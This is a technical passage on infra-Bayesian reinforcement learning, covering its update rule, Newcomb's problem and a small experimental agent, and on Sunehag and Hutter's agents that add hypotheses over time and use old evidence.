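Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the rule as a formula. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. It values a plan with return $g$ at $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[g] + b$, and the agent uses the lowest of these values. Let $L$ be 1 for histories that fit the new observation and 0 for all others. The update is

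$$(\lambda\mu,\; b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big).$$

The first part keeps only the histories consistent with the observations, as Bayes' rule does, which scales each environment by its likelihood. The second part increases the offset by the return from the branches that did not happen. The agent then rescales the whole set so that a guaranteed return of 0 has value 0 and a guaranteed return of 1 has value 1.

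The shrinking would do harm without the offset. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and one environment gave the observation probability 0.5 while another gave it 0.01, the second environment's value after shrinking could be at most 0.01. It would nearly always be the worst case, so the agent would plan for the environment that fits the observation worst. The offset adds back the return that the second environment would have given in the other 99% of cases.

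If the set has only one member, the offset adds the same amount to every remaining plan, so it makes no difference and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Otherwise, unlike Bayes' rule, the update depends on the return $g$, so two agents with the same starting hypotheses and history can end up with different beliefs if they have different goals.

Under this rule, an agent that has seen heads still cares what it would have earned after tails, which may seem odd. One could object that the original plan was a mistake from the present point of view. Defenders of the rule answer that Bayes' rule is open to the same objection, since it also ties present beliefs to a past prior. They add that guarantees about learning are stated from the starting point, so the agent must stay consistent with it. This is again the argument for time consistency, and it is strongest for an agent whose starting point was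 good.

A more practical worry is that an agent that always considers the worst case will be too cautious to act. It can avoid this by giving prior weights to whole sets of environments. Suppose it gives weight 0.95 to an ordinary pair of levers and 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything may happen. Under the second hypothesis every action has the same worst case, so the hypothesis adds the same amount to each action's value and doesn't affect the choice between them. The agent's choice depends only on hypotheses under which some actions have a better worst case than others.

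A set of environments can also represent a situation that depends on the agent's whole policy, which a single one of AIXI's environments cannot do. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a box containing a thousand dollars. A predictor puts a million dollars in the closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. Diffractor and Vanessa use one environment for each possible prediction and add a fictional rule that the agent receives an enormous reward if its choice differs from the prediction. The worst case for each choice is then the environment with the correct prediction, where taking one box yields a million dollars and taking both yields a thousand, so the agent takes one.

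Aryal and colleagues built the first small infra-Bayesian learning agent, for problems such as choosing among levers, where nothing carries over from one step to the next except what the agent has learned. The update never creates new corners in the set, so the program only has to store a finite list of them. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, the agent's worst-case loss relative to the best policy was lower than that of classical learners, and it took one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent designed for the worst case is expected to have a lower worst-case loss, so the experiment mainly shows that the method can run. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of how to handle traps, where an action may have irreversible consequences.

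### Adding hypotheses over time

When two theories both fail, scientists usually look for a third. An agent can't find a new hypothesis by discarding or reweighting the ones it already has. *Learning Agents with Evolving Hypothesis Classes* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) describes an agent that works with a short list of explicit hypotheses and adds new ones over time.

The hypotheses are laws that predict some features of the next percept, as in the structured classes described earlier. In one example, it is a law that an agent that walks from its office to the kitchen ends up at the coffee machine. The agent can predict only the probability that the machine is crowded, which is lower after five on a Friday. The agent combines laws with such correlations to get a full prediction, but it discards a law only when a definite prediction fails. This lets it handle some uncertainty and still use the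 simple rule for deterministic programs.

The chance that the agent adds a law $\tau$ at a given time is the product of two probabilities: that the law comes up for consideration, and that it is true given the history. The first is

$$2^{-K(\tau \mid s_1,\ldots,s_n)},$$

where $s_1,\ldots,s_n$ are the laws suggested before and $K(\tau \mid s_1,\ldots,s_n)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $\tau$ when given them. A small change to a familiar law is therefore more likely to come up than something wholly new. Among the laws on its list, the agent is optimistic, as in the earlier work on finite classes. The number of laws introduced again limits the number of contradictions, but this limits the agent's errors only once the true laws are on the list.

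Adding hypotheses raises a question that philosophers of science also ask, which is how observations made before anyone thought of a theory can support it. AIXI does not face this question because it considers every computable theory from the start. For Sunehag and Hutter, old evidence counts when it helps to decide which laws to add to the hypotheses.

Suppose the agent with the two wrong coins sees 55 heads in 100 tosses and only then considers a fair coin as a new hypothesis. Those tosses are about 7,300 times as probable under the fair coin as under the 3/4 coin, the current favourite. If the agent ignored them, it would need about 62 new tosses on average to gather equally strong evidence. It is therefore useful to store the history, or at least the counts of heads and tails, even after the agent has used it to update every current hypothesis.

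Some philosophers have questioned whether science is rational if scientists believe a theory only because they haven't thought of a better one. Sunehag and Hutter grant that this falls short of the Bayesian ideal, which requires giving every alternative positive weight from the beginning. They propose a weaker standard that requires scientists to be more likely to think of theories that the evidence makes more probable, to test theories against the evidence once they think of them, and to run experiments that eventually expose the false ones. A false theory can still last a long time if it is useful, because people who rely on it mostly do things that confirm it.

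The approach depends on a process that will eventually suggest the true laws. It also assumes that the agent already has suitable features for stating them, which Sunehag and Hutter admit is unrealistic. When a prediction fails, the features may be wrong rather than the law. Scientists have sometimes revived a rejected theory after concluding that the observations against it were mistaken or misread. An agent that permanently discards laws could do the same only if its sampling process could suggest an old law again.
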